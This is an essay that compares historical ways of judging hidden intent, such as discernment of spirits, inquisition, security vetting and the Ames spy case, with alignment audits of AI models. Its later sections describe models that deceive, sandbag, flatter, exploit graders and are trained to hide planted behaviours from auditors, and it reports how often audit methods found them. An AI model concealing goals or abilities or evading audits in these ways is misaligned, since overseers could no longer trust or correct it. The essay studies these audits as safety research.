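# Historical methods for judging the hidden intentions of agents that can deceive, and their use on AI

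## The problem of judging someone who may be pretending

Theologians, confessors, inquisitors and intelligence officers have all had to decide whether a person, or sometimes a spirit, was what it appeared to be. Over many centuries they developed procedures for this, including background checks, long observation, careful questioning, hidden tests, torture and offers of pardon. Researchers who examine artificial intelligence (AI) models for deceptive behaviour now face a similar task, and some of their methods look much like the old ones.

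In all these cases, a capable deceiver produces the same signs as an honest person. A heretic in hiding goes to Mass and recites the creed. A false defector sent by a hostile intelligence service tells the story it wrote for him, which includes grievances and a few true secrets. Medieval theologians thought that a demon posing as an angel might recommend prayer and fasting for a long time. An examiner who adds up the good signs learns only that the subject is either honest or good at deceiving. He needs signs that a deceiver could not produce, or could produce only with great effort or sacrifice.

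### The examiners

Spiritual directors were mostly clergy who guided other people's prayer. When someone in their care reported a vision, an impulse or a prophecy, they had to judge whether it came from God, a demon or the person's own mind. Christians call this practice the discernment of spirits. Theologians took over when a visionary gathered a following or had messages for rulers. Jean Gerson, chancellor of the University of Paris, wrote a treatise on testing spirits in 1415, while the Council of Constance was considering the revelations of Bridget of Sweden. Examiners had to consider that the visionary might be lying or ill, and that even if she was sincere, the spirit might be lying to her. Paul had warned the Corinthians that Satan can pass for an angel of light. The examiners feared that a demon would lead a soul by small steps into pride and error, and that a popular prophet would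 take many other souls along. They had no power over the spirit, but they could order the visionary to keep silent or to stop writing, and they could hand the matter to a court.

From the 1230s the Church appointed judges, called inquisitors, to find heretics, question them and obtain a confession or retraction. Their early subjects in southern France were Cathars and Waldensians. Inquisitors particularly feared heretics who would swear to any doctrine and go on teaching the opposite in private. An inquisitor could summon a suspect, demand an oath, keep him in prison for years and, after a papal bull of 1252, have him tortured. Inquisitors handed heretics who refused to recant over to the secular authorities to be burned.

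Like inquisitors, confessors wanted a true and complete confession, but they worked under nearly opposite conditions. The Church had required adults to confess at least once a year since 1215, and confessors worried that penitents would hold back their worst sin or feel no sorrow for it. A confessor could ask questions, set a penance or refuse absolution, but he could do little else because the seal of confession forbade him to repeat what he had heard.

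Intelligence services judge defectors, recruited agents and their own staff. They try to establish the bona fides of a defector or agent, meaning that he is what he claims to be and is not under enemy control. They vet staff by checking their backgrounds, loyalties and weaknesses before and during access to secrets. They fear the false source who feeds them an enemy's story and the trusted employee who carries secrets out. They can refuse a clearance, carry out surveillance and interrogate people, and in wartime they can execute them. An examiner's powers also affect his evidence, because the same confession is different evidence when he can have the speaker put to death than when he cannot punish him.

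The sociologist Erving Goffman's *Strategic Interaction* (1969) offers a reason to consider priests and spies together. It relates the work of intelligence agencies to other settings in which people control information. As the sociologist Gary Marx summarises the point, anyone seeking intelligence must allow for a rival who is managing the impression he gives, whether the medium is an electronic transmission, a smoke signal or a face.

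### Signals and indices

The political scientist Robert Jervis introduced the usual terms for discussing reliable signs in *The Logic of Images in International Relations* (1970). A signal is a statement or act whose meaning depends on an understanding between sender and receiver, like a promise, a diplomatic note or a creed. Anyone can send one. An index is a statement or act that the observer believes is tied to the truth about the sender, so that someone for whom it was false could not easily produce it. Jack Snyder, in *Robert Jervis* (2000), gives two grounds for that belief: faking the index would require too great a sacrifice, or the index is too integral to the actor's make-up. A defector who betrays his old service's best agents is an example of the first, because a service sending a false defector would have to sacrifice those agents. A blush is an example of the second, because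 few people can blush at will.

In private diplomacy, a negotiator will say that he intends to keep an agreement whether or not he means it. Wong (2016), in *Emotions and the Communication of Intentions in Face-to-face Diplomacy*, explains that rational-choice theorists therefore call such conversation "cheap talk". One of them, James Fearon, argues that a leader's public commitments are more credible than his private ones because he will suffer at home if he backs down. Wong thinks this account misses the emotional cues that diplomats use all the time when they meet face to face. During talks in 1991, a Syrian minister warned President Hafez al-Assad that the American Secretary of State, James Baker, was really angry. Assad was puzzled, since they were only negotiating, but then he met Baker's eye and seemed to sense that he had reached a limit. Wong presents such episodes as a test of plausibility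 and not as proof. That caution is right, because the story comes from Baker's own memoir and Baker had every reason to want his anger believed.

Punishing deception afterwards can also keep a sign fairly reliable even if it is easy to fake. The dark throat patch of a house sparrow signals fighting strength, and other sparrows harass or exclude a bird whose patch proves misleading. Courts try to do the same with oaths and punishments for perjury. The method depends on someone discovering the lie and being able to punish the liar, and a theologian dealing with a demon could count on neither.

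An index rests on the observer's belief in a tie between the sign and the truth, and the subject may find out what the observer believes. This was Goffman's subject. García Landa (2008), in *Teoría paranoica de la observación mutua*, goes through the stages that Goffman distinguished, which are easy to follow with a customs officer who watches travellers' eyes:

- A traveller with nothing to hide looks wherever he happens to look. Goffman calls this an unwitting move.
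- The officer takes what he sees at face value, which is a naive move.
- A smuggler who has heard that officers distrust averted eyes holds the officer's gaze. This is a control move.
- The officer begins to look for a gaze that is a little too steady, an uncovering move.
- A better smuggler glances away now and then, a counter-uncovering move.

Goffman concluded that an observer should be suspicious of the very sign he regards as incorruptible, because it is also "the best evidence for the subject to tamper with". He also thought that an observer could not solve this problem by relying on many small independent details that all agree. A subject who knows that people trust such agreement can arrange it. The observer may then alternate between feeling that he is too suspicious and feeling that he has walked into a trap.

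Goffman thought deception could still sometimes be detected, because subjects cannot completely control their expressive behaviour. He observed that many people are willing to tell a flat lie, but few can do it without some outward sign. An index can therefore keep working if the subject does not know that the examiner is reading it, or knows but cannot do anything about it.

An examiner also has to decide how much cunning to assume. *Erving Goffman as Sorcerer's Apprentice* (Jaworski, 2019) reports that at a 1964 conference of strategists in California, Goffman proposed that analysts begin "with pure strategy between implacable, ungovernable, dishonest enemies" and work back from there, and the defence analyst Daniel Ellsberg asked why. Any examiner could usefully ask the same question, because most of the people he judges may not be enemies, and the proportion who are greatly affects how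 far he can rely on his evidence.

### What a piece of evidence is worth

The base rate is the share of deceivers in the group being examined. A false positive is judging an honest subject deceptive, and a false negative is judging a deceptive subject honest. How much a sign should change the examiner's judgment depends on its likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the sign if the subject is deceptive divided by its probability if the subject is honest.

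Suppose an examiner questions 100 people, ten of whom are deceivers, so the base rate is 10%. Of the honest people, 80% answer calmly, and so do 80% of the deceivers, who have rehearsed. The likelihood ratio of calm is 80% divided by 80%, which is 1. Seventy-two honest people and eight deceivers are calm, so the chance that a calm person is a deceiver is 8 in 80, or 10%. This is the same as the base rate, so the examiner learns nothing about who is a deceiver by watching for calm, however long he watches.

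Now let him find a better sign. Say that 80% of the deceivers stumble over some detail of the town they claim to come from, and only 20% of the honest people do. The likelihood ratio is 4. The general rule, which follows from Bayes' theorem, is that the odds of deception after seeing the evidence equal the odds before multiplied by the likelihood ratio:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

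Here the odds go from 1:9 to 4:9, or about 31%. In numbers of people, eight deceivers stumble and so do 18 honest subjects. An examiner who condemned everyone who stumbled would be wrong more than twice as often as he was right, and he would still let two deceivers go. If only one person in 1,000 were a deceiver, the same stumble would leave the chance of deceit at about 0.4%. (The same arithmetic limits what polygraph screening can do.)

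Jervis's and Goffman's ideas fit this scheme. A signal that anyone can send has a likelihood ratio close to 1, and a good index has one far from 1. When deceivers learn which stumble the examiner is looking for and study the town, their chance of stumbling falls from 80% towards the honest person's 20%, and the ratio falls towards 1. If they study too hard and stumble only 5% of the time, the ratio drops to a quarter, and a stumble becomes evidence of honesty. This is why it can be reasonable to suspect an alibi that is too perfect.

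Examiners have seldom known the base rate of deception, and they are prone to guess too high. In *Strategic Deception and Counterdeception* (1981), the intelligence analyst Richards Heuer used findings from cognitive psychology to explain why. People judge how common something is by how easily they can recall examples, and famous deceptions are easier to recall than the many occasions when no one was deceiving anyone. Heuer added that staff whose job is to watch for an event tend to overestimate its probability. Inquisitors had a similar job, so they may have made the same error.

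### What deception means for an AI model

*I'm Sorry Dave* (2025) takes a widely accepted account of human trustworthiness from personnel security and tries it out on AI. The account has four parts: benign intentions, integrity, competence and consistency. According to the paper, the last three carry over to AI systems reasonably well, while benign intentions are less clear-cut. Deceit in people is normally a matter of intention, so researchers have looked for a definition that works without it. Chen, Fang, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *AI Deception*, borrow one from the study of animal signals. They count a model's output as deceptive if it leads someone to a belief at odds with the model's own, the person then acts reasonably on that belief, and the action actually or potentially benefits the model. For example, a coding model that has failed to fix a program might report that all the tests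 pass. The user believes the report and accepts the work, and the model scores a success. Hallucination, in which a model produces false or unfounded content because of some defect in its abilities, falls outside the definition on the grounds that the model gains nothing from the reader's response. But training that rewards confident answers gives a model something to gain from an invented one, so the distinction is not always clear. The definition also still compares the user's belief with the model's, which leaves open whether a model has beliefs in the required sense.

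Researchers look for such behaviour because they have already observed it. Chen and colleagues cite experiments in which models flattered users, fabricated statements, left out unfavourable information and concealed what they were able to do. They also give a reason to expect more, which is that many training methods reward a model more for hiding an objective or an ability than for showing it. Training meant to produce good behaviour may therefore produce the appearance of it, and the examiner faces the same difficulty as with the heretic who attends Mass. The survey also calls deception inevitable once a model has enough capability, an incentive and a suitable occasion, which is a stronger claim than a collection of examples can support.

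### Keeping score

Measuring how often a method works requires ground truth, meaning independent knowledge of who was deceiving. Historical examiners usually lacked it and often used their own verdicts instead. Inquisitors counted a suspect who confessed as a heretic, and one who kept denying everything despite witnesses as an obstinate heretic. Heuer describes the same problem in intelligence work, where an analyst who assumes deception can make almost any evidence fit. The hypothesis then becomes "almost immune to disconfirmation", as the CIA found with the Soviet defector Yuri Nosenko.

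Later verdicts do not necessarily show whether an earlier one was right. A church court at Rouen condemned Joan of Arc in 1431 and rejected the voices she said she heard. Another church court annulled the judgment in 1456, after the French had won the war, and a pope declared her a saint in 1920. Anyone who wants to say whether the judges of 1431 were right about the voices has to rely on someone else's verdict, and none of the later authorities could independently check where the voices came from.

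Military deception is easier to score, because later events show whether the attack followed the plans. Heuer reports a study by Barton Whaley of 68 cases of strategic surprise or deception between 1914 and 1968. In ten of them, detailed plans of attack had reached the defenders beforehand. Five sets of plans were fabrications and five were real leaks. The defenders accepted all five fabrications and rejected four of the five genuine plans. They were right once in ten cases, when random guessing would have got about five right. Ten cases are very few, and a collection of surprises and deceptions probably leaves out many occasions when the defenders judged correctly and nothing memorable happened. Still, the errors went both ways, and false positives, in which something genuine is judged deceptive, tend to be missing from the record. In November 1977 Israeli military intelligence judged that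 President Sadat's offer to visit Jerusalem was most likely cover for an Egyptian attack. The mistake came to light because Sadat made the visit. An honest defector turned away by an intelligence service, or a harmless villager convicted by an inquisitor, rarely gets a similar chance to prove the examiner wrong.

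## Checking a person before and after granting trust

Vetting usually starts before anyone suspects the person of anything. A government hiring a clerk has the applicant's own account of his life, and whatever banks, police forces and former colleagues have on record or remember. The applicant has little control over this outside information, so vetting consists largely of checking his account against it.

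### The procedure and its criteria

In the United States, an applicant for a security clearance fills in long forms listing addresses, jobs, relatives abroad, debts and arrests. Investigators check the answers against police and credit records and interview people who know the applicant. The CIA and some other agencies add a polygraph, a machine that records breathing, sweating and pulse during questioning. An adjudicator then reads the file and decides whether to grant the clearance. Agencies traditionally repeated the check at intervals, and by 1991 the CIA did so every five years.

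Adjudicators in the executive branch use the Security Executive Agent's *National Security Adjudicative Guidelines* (2017), usually called SEAD 4. Its thirteen headings are allegiance to the United States, foreign influence, foreign preference, sexual behaviour, personal conduct, finances, alcohol, drugs, psychological conditions, criminal conduct, handling of protected information, outside activities and use of information technology. The guidelines offer no way to prove loyalty: "There is no positive test for allegiance, but there are negative indicators." Many of the other headings cover weaknesses that a foreign service could exploit, or habits that suggest carelessness. A large debt, for example, shows that an offer of money might tempt someone, but not that he is disloyal.

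The adjudicator must apply what the directive calls the whole-person concept, which means considering all reliable information about the applicant, good and bad. For any misconduct, the adjudicator considers how serious it was, how long ago it happened, how old the applicant was, why they did it, whether it leaves them open to pressure and whether they are likely to do it again. The directive lists nine such factors without weights, and the adjudicator combines them into an "overall common sense judgment", so two adjudicators could reasonably disagree about the same file.

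Adjudicators must resolve any doubt in favour of national security, so they can refuse someone they think is probably honest. Deliberately lying on the forms also counts against an applicant in its own right, so hiding a debt can harm him more than the debt would have. The rule against lying matters because the whole process depends on applicants' answers, which investigators use to decide where to look.

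### The London Reception Centre

During the Second World War MI5, the British security service, had to vet people whose records were in German-occupied countries. In 1940 its officers, who had little training, questioned refugees briefly at the ports. From January 1941 most arrivals from allied and neutral countries were instead sent to a former school building in Wandsworth, south London, and could not leave until MI5 had cleared them. The authorities named the site the London Reception Centre to hide that it was a detention camp.

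About 34,000 civilians passed through the camp by May 1945. MI5 held fewer than 300 for further investigation and confirmed fifty of them as enemy agents. Historians know of only three agents who got past the camp. On these figures, about one arrival in 640 was an agent, compared with at least one in six of those MI5 held. MI5 was therefore roughly 130 times as likely to hold an agent as to hold someone who was not one. This likelihood ratio is far higher than any single sign of nervousness could give.

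The figure is rough, since it counts only the spies Britain eventually learned about. Not all of the other 250 were mistakes either. MI5 also held people it called renegades, who had lied about their past but were not agents. But MI5 could check its judgments unusually well, because British codebreakers were reading much of the German secret service's radio traffic. One intercepted message exposed two Norwegian agents who had fooled the camp's staff and then joined the Norwegian forces.

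MI5 achieved this mainly by taking its time. The average stay rose from one day in January 1941 to eleven days by August 1942. Each officer dealt with three or four detainees a day in October 1941, but only one a day by February 1943. MI5 also built up an index so that its officers could compare a man's story with what earlier arrivals had told them. Sometimes people outside MI5 provided the check. MI5 released one man, who passed as a Pole raised in Greece, to the Greek Mission in London. The Greeks sent him back until their own authorities could confirm his story, and he then admitted that he was Herbert Ernst Hintz, a German farmer who had deserted. MI5 thought this second story was probably true, but still classed him as undesirable because he had lied about his age and so had avoided accounting for five years of his life.

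The Germans learned about the camp and briefed at least one agent, the Dutch post office clerk Johannes Dronkers, on what to expect there. He arrived by small boat, but the interrogators did not believe him, and the British hanged him on the last day of 1942. The camp may also have discouraged other attempts, which would not appear in its statistics. Most arrivals were honest, but men who had risked their lives to join the Allied forces spent days or weeks locked up, and in 1942 the commandant reported that some had become suicidal over the delay. They stayed longer partly because military intelligence wanted to learn what they knew about occupied Europe, and not because MI5 expected to find many spies.

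### From negative to positive vetting

Governments had to decide whether to trust their own civil servants without detaining them first. *The Secret History of UK Security Vetting from 1909 to the Present* (Gonzales, 2026) reviews the historian Daniel Lomas's book of the same name, which traces how Britain did this. In 1945 Igor Gouzenko, a Soviet military intelligence officer in Ottawa, defected with telegrams that revealed Soviet spy networks in Canada. Investigators also identified the British physicist Alan Nunn May as a Soviet spy. In March 1948 the British government announced that it would keep communists and fascists out of sensitive work, though it had been screening people secretly since the war.

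At that time Britain used negative vetting, in which officials checked a person's name against MI5's files and criminal records without telling or interviewing him. Anyone without a file passed, so a careful spy could pass too. In 1951 the diplomats Guy Burgess and Donald Maclean, whom Soviet intelligence had recruited in the 1930s, fled to the Soviet Union. Britain brought in positive vetting, under which investigators actively made enquiries about people in the most secret posts. They asked about politics and "character defects", by which they meant money trouble, drinking and homosexuality. Sex between men was then a crime, so the law created much of the blackmail risk that the vetters feared.

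Negative vetting continued for everyone else, on a scale that historians long underestimated. A well-known earlier account put the number of civil servants dismissed on security grounds at 25 by the early 1980s. Gonzales reports figures recovered by Lomas showing that in 1967 alone, officials rejected 2,373 people already in government service and 3,790 applicants, or 2.6% of 233,000 cases. Even if sixty of those 6,163 people had been spies, an extraordinary number, about 99% of those rejected would not have been. Prejudice also affected who was rejected. One man at the Foreign Office thought a Chinese surname was enough to expect that an applicant would yield to pressure from China, whatever his merits. Lomas concludes that vetting tends to react to the last threat, and the history supports his conclusion.

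### Aldrich Ames

The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *An Assessment of the Aldrich H. Ames Espionage Case* (1994) describes how a spy got through all of these checks. Ames joined the CIA full time in 1962. In his entrance polygraph he admitted that he and a friend had drunkenly "borrowed" a liquor store's delivery bicycle. He passed, and investigators found nothing against him in police or credit records. They were probably right to clear him, because by his own account he first thought of spying in the winter of 1984–85, nearly 23 years after he joined.

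By then he had many of the problems that vetters look for. He drank heavily. He had left a briefcase of classified papers on a New York subway train. In Mexico City he had begun an unreported affair with Rosario Casas, a Colombian diplomat and paid CIA source, and his divorce left him owing about $46,000. Little of this reached the people who needed to know it. In 1983 managers who didn't know about his drinking in Mexico made him chief of the counterintelligence branch for Soviet operations, where he could find out about almost every Soviet source the CIA had.

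In April 1985 Ames left an envelope at the Soviet embassy in Washington and asked for $50,000. The Soviets paid him in May. On 13 June, unprompted, he gave them papers that he had carried out of headquarters in plastic bags. The papers identified more than ten of the most important CIA and FBI sources. The Soviet authorities arrested one source after another and executed ten of them. For years the CIA considered other explanations, such as broken codes, a break-in at the US embassy in Moscow and betrayal by a former officer, Edward Lee Howard. Meanwhile the KGB, the Soviet security service, supplied false leads to keep the CIA busy.

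During a routine polygraph in May 1986, Ames reacted when the examiner asked whether a foreign service had tried to recruit him. He explained that he worked against the Soviets and worried that they might approach him in Rome, his next post. The examiner accepted this, repeated the questions and passed him. FBI specialists who studied the charts in 1993 thought that nobody had resolved the reaction, and they saw further signs of deception on the question about disclosing secrets.

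The money was easier to see. Between April 1985 and November 1993 Ames took home $336,164 in salary and spent at least $1,397,300. Colleagues in Rome talked openly about his spending, and he let them believe that Rosario, by now his wife, came from a rich family. In 1989 he paid $540,000 in cash for a house in Virginia. It then took more than four years to catch him:

- **November 1989.** A colleague who knew that Rosario's family was not wealthy reports that Ames is living beyond his means.
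- **January 1990.** The Treasury finds three large cash transactions. The one investigator on the case leaves for a two-month training course, and on his return his superiors give him other leads.
- **December 1990.** The investigator asks for a new background check and a polygraph.
- **April 1991.** Co-workers tell the background investigators about the house, the drinking and the frequent contacts with Soviet officials. One says he would not be surprised if Ames turned out to be a spy, then takes it back because Ames does not fit the profile. The polygraph examiner sees none of this. Ames shows deception about foreign contacts, returns four days later and passes.
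- **July 1991.** A CIA officer in Bogotá reports, on thin evidence, that the in-laws are well off. By autumn investigators have put the inquiry on hold.
- **1992.** A joint CIA and FBI team obtains his bank and credit card records.
- **21 February 1994.** FBI agents arrest him outside his home.

The investigators had good reason to take the story about rich in-laws seriously. In 1988 one of them had begun a year-long inquiry into another officer in Ames's division, who also spent far more than he earned and had trouble with polygraphs. That officer's money came from a spouse's inheritance, but the CIA took him off sensitive work anyway. Drinking and poor discipline did not distinguish Ames either. The same investigator reviewed 90 employees of another CIA office that year and complained that it had "so many problem personalities" that no one stood out.

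The evidence that finally counted came from comparing dates, which showed that Ames had deposited large sums soon after meetings with his Soviet contact, Sergey Chuvakhin. Rich in-laws could explain the money but not the timing. The CIA could have looked for this pattern in 1990, but officials in its Office of Security later said they had not known they could legally ask the banks. Ames had expected questions and had prepared a notarised letter saying that his mother-in-law had given him the house, but according to the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence, no one ever asked. Nor did anyone do much to limit his access in the meantime. In October 1990, when questions about his wealth were already open, he moved to a post from which he could identify virtually every American double agent.

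### When the intention comes after the clearance

No check in 1962 could have found an intention that Ames formed in 1985. Similarly, Robert Hanssen joined the FBI in 1976, first sold secrets to the Soviets in 1979 and spied on and off until his arrest in 2001. The FBI never gave him a polygraph in all that time. Ana Montes, by contrast, had already agreed to work for Cuba when she joined the Defense Intelligence Agency in 1985. She passed a polygraph in 1994, and the FBI did not arrest her until 2001. An inquiry into her finances would have found nothing, because she spied out of conviction and lived on her salary.

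Most known American spies were more like Ames and Hanssen. The Pentagon's Defense Personnel Security Research Center (PERSEREC) has studied Americans who spied from 1947 onwards and found that few took their jobs in order to spy. Most decided later, often because of debts, a grievance or a crisis at home. This is a good argument for checking people again, but a weaker one against checking them at the start, because entry vetting may have kept out people who already meant to spy, and they would not appear in the data. The data also leave out spies who have not been caught, and people who, like Montes, took the job in order to spy are harder to catch.

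Checking again has its own risks. The CIA hired Edward Lee Howard in 1981 and prepared him for a post in Moscow, which meant telling him about operations there. In 1983 he made damaging admissions during a polygraph, and the CIA abruptly dismissed him. He grew bitter, and by early 1985 he was apparently giving the KGB what he knew. The re-check had correctly identified an unsuitable officer, but the way the CIA dismissed him contributed to his betrayal.

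American agencies have moved from periodic re-checks to continuous vetting, in which computers automatically search financial, criminal and public records. Gonzales, writing in June 2026, calls this change revolutionary and says that most security organisations have turned to persistent, data-driven monitoring, including automated financial checks and AI that looks for unusual behaviour. Britain's record on what it calls aftercare has been poor. Continuous vetting might well have helped with Ames, since the transactions that the Treasury reported in 1990 included a $13,000 cash deposit from 1985. However, he generally kept his deposits under $10,000 to avoid bank reporting rules. Someone also has to follow up the alerts, and in 1990 the CIA had only one investigator on the Ames case, who was away on a course. If a system flagged just 1% of a million honest employees each year, investigators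 would have to clear 10,000 innocent people while looking for a handful of spies.

### Auditing a model before release

The closest AI counterpart to vetting is the alignment audit, a search for hidden or unintended behaviour in a model, ideally before its developer releases it. Auditors can measure how well their methods work more easily than MI5 or the CIA can, because researchers can train a model to have a hidden behaviour and then ask people who do not know what it is to find it. A model trained this way is called a model organism.

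Samuel Marks and colleagues, most of them at the AI company Anthropic, ran such a game in 2025. They trained a model to seek high scores by exploiting errors in the system that graded its answers, and to conceal this objective. The three teams that could study the model's internals and training data discovered the objective, but a fourth team that could only converse with the model did not. In December 2025 the UK's AI Security Institute, or AISI, published the results of a game that tested ten methods for detecting sandbagging, in which a model hides an ability by doing badly on purpose. There too, the models' outputs alone were not enough to identify which ones were sandbagging.

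Games with human players need experts with time to spare, and players cannot replay a game once they know the answer. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) therefore used an AI investigator, which could start each game without knowing the answer. The investigator examined 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users, favouring Russia in policy discussions, inventing citations on AI safety or trying to make users emotionally attached.

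The researchers planted each behaviour in some models by training them on conversations in which an assistant behaved that way. They trained others on 40,000 invented documents reporting that the model itself behaved that way, which was enough to produce the behaviour. Many of the models readily confessed when asked, so the researchers collected the prompts that drew confessions and trained the models to answer them without revealing the behaviour. The milder version of this training used only examples of good evasions, while the harsher one also penalised the original confessions. Combining fourteen behaviours, two ways of planting them and two kinds of training against confession gave 56 models.

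The investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model. It questioned each target at length, then submitted ten guesses, and succeeded if any was right. It did this 16 times for every model with each set of tools.

| What the investigator could use | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary conversation | 35.5% |
| Conversation, plus having the target continue raw text | 58.0% |
| Conversation, plus having the target write the user's messages | 53.2% |
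| Conversation, plus writing the first words of the target's answers | 51.6% |
| Conversation, plus reports from an earlier automated audit | 30.9% |
| Conversation, plus adjusting the target's internals towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three best methods all take the target out of its usual role as an assistant answering a question. They worked only when a second model supplied many varied prompts. When the investigator had the same techniques but not the second model, it did no better than with conversation alone, and it never tried text continuation in two thirds of the runs that offered it.

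Extra evidence sometimes made investigations worse. Investigators who read the reports from the earlier audit asked the target about a third as many questions, and half of them looked for things the reports had suggested, such as a drive for self-preservation. Targets adjusted towards honesty often confessed to faults they did not have. The CIA's search for Ames lost years in a similar way, as investigators followed leads that looked more urgent than the dull work of checking his bank records.

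Success also depended heavily on how the researchers had trained the target. Averaged over all the tools, the investigator found the behaviour 51.3% of the time in models that had learned it from documents and had the milder training against confession, and 22.2% of the time in models that had learned it from conversations and had the harsher training. On these harder targets, no tool beat ordinary conversation by more than 2.1 percentage points. Sheshadri and colleagues warn that nobody knows which kind of target a future advanced model will resemble, so a developer who tested its audit only on the easier targets could become badly overconfident.

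Every target had a planted behaviour and the investigator had instructions to find it, so the base rate of hidden behaviour in this experiment was 100%. The scores therefore measure how often the investigator found something that was there, not how often it would accuse an innocent model. A method that allows ten guesses would probably produce many false accusations. Much stronger investigators than Haiku 4.5 now exist, though, and they may make better use of the same tools.

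It is also unclear how far these targets were lying. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) examined seven families of trained model organisms and found limited evidence that the models held the beliefs they were supposedly lying about. A model might deny that it flatters people simply because it was trained to say so. This matters less to an auditor who only wants to find harmful behaviour than to anyone who wants to know whether an audit would expose a model that understood what it was hiding and planned accordingly.

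### What a vetter and an auditor can know

A vetter works from scattered records of a person's past that other people made for their own purposes. An auditor working for an AI developer may have access to all of a model's training data, but nobody can read it all, and knowing what it contains is not enough to tell what the model learned from it. Auditors outside the company may not see the data at all.

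Investigators can sometimes recover parts of a model's training history. One AuditBench model gave only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers and behaved normally with everyone else, and the investigator rarely noticed this in conversation. When asked to write the user's side of a conversation, the model produced users who said they worked at Anthropic. The investigator then compared how the model treated staff from different companies and found the favouritism in 15 of 16 runs on one version of the model and 14 of 16 on another. A vetter cannot get a human applicant to reveal his past by having him speak as the people he used to meet.

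An auditor can also examine a model as often as he likes. In 1990 the CIA waited months to give Ames a polygraph because an unscheduled one might have alerted him. A model normally keeps no memory of earlier test conversations, although it may still suspect that it is being tested.

AI auditors, however, have no good equivalent of Ames's bank statements or of the colleague who knew that his in-laws were not rich. Most of what they can examine comes from the model itself or from the company that made it. The closest thing to an outside record is a log of what the model has done in use, which builds up only after people have begun to trust it.

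An audit of a model at release can remain informative for longer than a background check on a person. Ames changed between 1962 and 1985 without anyone at the CIA doing anything to him, whereas a model's weights, the numbers that training sets, stay the same until someone trains it again. But the model that praised Anthropic researchers would have looked normal to any auditor who never claimed to be an Anthropic researcher. A developer may also later connect a model to tools, records or users that the original audit did not cover. Such a change calls for a new audit even if the weights are the same, just as the CIA should have looked at Ames again before it put him in charge of Soviet counterintelligence.

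## Judging by conduct and its results over time

Early Christian churches had no records on visiting preachers, so they judged them by how they behaved as guests. The *Didache* (translated by Kirsopp Lake, 1912), a church handbook from the late first or early second century, includes rules for travelling apostles and prophets. An apostle could stay one day, or two if necessary, and take bread for the journey. If he stayed three days or asked for money, he was a false prophet. A prophet could not eat a meal he had ordered while speaking "in a spirit" (under inspiration). He could ask for money for people in need but not for himself, and he had to live by what he taught.

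Any church member could apply the *Didache*'s rules. Members had to turn away a teacher who contradicted what they had already learned, but they did not have to work out where a prophet's words came from. The text even forbade them to test a prophet while he was speaking in a spirit. The rules worked even when a swindler knew them, because obeying them limited his gain to two nights' lodging and some bread. They were little use against a false prophet who wanted followers more than food. They also exempted a prophet who had once proved genuine from most further scrutiny. If he did something strange, the church was to leave the judgment to God, provided he did not teach others to copy him. Continuous vetting, by contrast, assumes that people still need scrutiny after they have passed it once.

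### Coins and counterfeits

By the early fifth century, monks were turning the same suspicion on their own minds. John Cassian, who had lived among the hermits of Egypt, wrote up their teaching for readers in Gaul. In his *Conferences*, an abbot named Moses tells him that thoughts come from God, the devil or ourselves, and that a monk should examine them as a money-changer examines coins. The money-changer first checks whether the metal is gold or brass coloured to look like it. Moses compares the brass to a philosophy that merely sounds religious. A real gold coin may still carry a usurper's head, which Moses compares to Scripture quoted by the devil to Jesus with its meaning twisted. Another coin may have the right king's head but come from an illegal mint. Moses compares this one to pious projects that the devil recommends, such as extreme fasts, endless vigils or charitable visits that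 keep a monk away from his monastery. Finally, the money-changer weighs the coin in case it is too light.

Pious projects are the hardest to judge, because a practice such as fasting is good for a monk only up to a point. Moses advises the monk to drop a practice that seemed useful at first if it later begins to damage his religious life, so he has to wait and see what it does to him.

The historian Campagne (2024) explains in *Permiso para creer, licencia para dudar* that Cassian saw the spirits to be examined less as outside beings than as the sins and temptations they stood for. Later theologians applied the scheme to other people's visions, which they could judge to be true, a deception by the visionary or a spirit, or a sincere mistake in which the visionary took her own thought for a message from heaven.

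Jean Gerson, the Paris chancellor, recognized that people could be honestly mistaken about their visions. *How to Deal with the Restless Dead?*, by the historian Edwards, describes how he allowed for physical illness, melancholy and delusion, and for people who sought spiritual comfort so compulsively that they began to perceive it. An examiner who looks only for signs of lying will miss such a person, because she has no false story to keep straight and no reason to be nervous. Any problem is more likely to show in how she lives and what her visions lead her to do.

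### Gerson's criteria

Gerson wrote *On Distinguishing True Visions from False* in 1401 to guide his brother, a monk. He reused the comparison with coins and matched five qualities of good gold to virtues. Its weight is humility, so a person who enjoys being known for her visions is suspect. Its flexibility is discretion, the willingness to take advice and avoid extremes. Its durability is patience through illness and insults. The image stamped on it is truth, and its colour is charity. One of his examples was a woman of Arras who was starving herself because she believed God had commanded it, though Gerson thought the command came from a demon.

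In his treatise of 1415, *On the Testing of Spirits*, he gave the examiner six questions:

- Who has had the revelation? Gerson wanted to know about her health, her judgment and how new she was to the religious life, since beginners tend to be overexcited.
- What does it say and mean? It must be true and agree with Scripture.
- Why is it supposed to have happened? God would not send a vision to satisfy curiosity or vanity.
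- To whom did she go for advice? She should have gone to a sensible director before she went looking for an audience.
- What kind of life does she lead? Gerson describes a woman who craved recognition, talked constantly about her experiences and would live only among clerics.
- Where does the revelation come from? The candidates are God, a good angel, an evil angel and the human spirit.

The examiner wants to answer the last of these questions, and the other five supply evidence. Nearly all of that evidence is about the person and her behaviour, because Gerson and his colleagues were coming to think that a demon could produce almost any bodily sign. Gerson also denied that there was a general and infallible rule for testing spirits, and he thought that a neat list of questions gave readers a false sense of clarity. The examiner needed theological training and some personal experience of prayer.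 Directors could go further and give a visionary an unwelcome order to see whether she obeyed.

### Good beginnings and bad ends

Ignatius of Loyola, who founded the Jesuits, began writing the *Spiritual Exercises* in the 1520s. It is a course of prayer lasting about a month, with one set of rules for beginners, whom the devil tempts with obvious sins, and another for devout people, to whom he suggests things that look holy. Ignatius wrote that the devil starts with good thoughts that suit a devout person, then gradually draws that person towards his own ends.

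Ignatius therefore told people to watch the whole course of a thought. If its beginning, middle and end are all good, he taught, it comes from a good spirit. If it ends in something bad, distracting, or merely less good than what the person had already planned, or if it leaves her weak and troubled, it comes from the enemy. Once she has recognised the enemy by what Ignatius called his serpent's tail, she should go back over the sequence step by step to find where it began to turn and learn how this deceiver works on her in particular.

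Ignatius had judged his own thoughts by their results. When he began to study Latin in Barcelona, in his thirties, many spiritual insights came to him whenever he tried to memorise grammar. He noticed that they did not come when he prayed or heard Mass. The thoughts themselves were holy, but they kept him from learning Latin, so he decided that they were a temptation.

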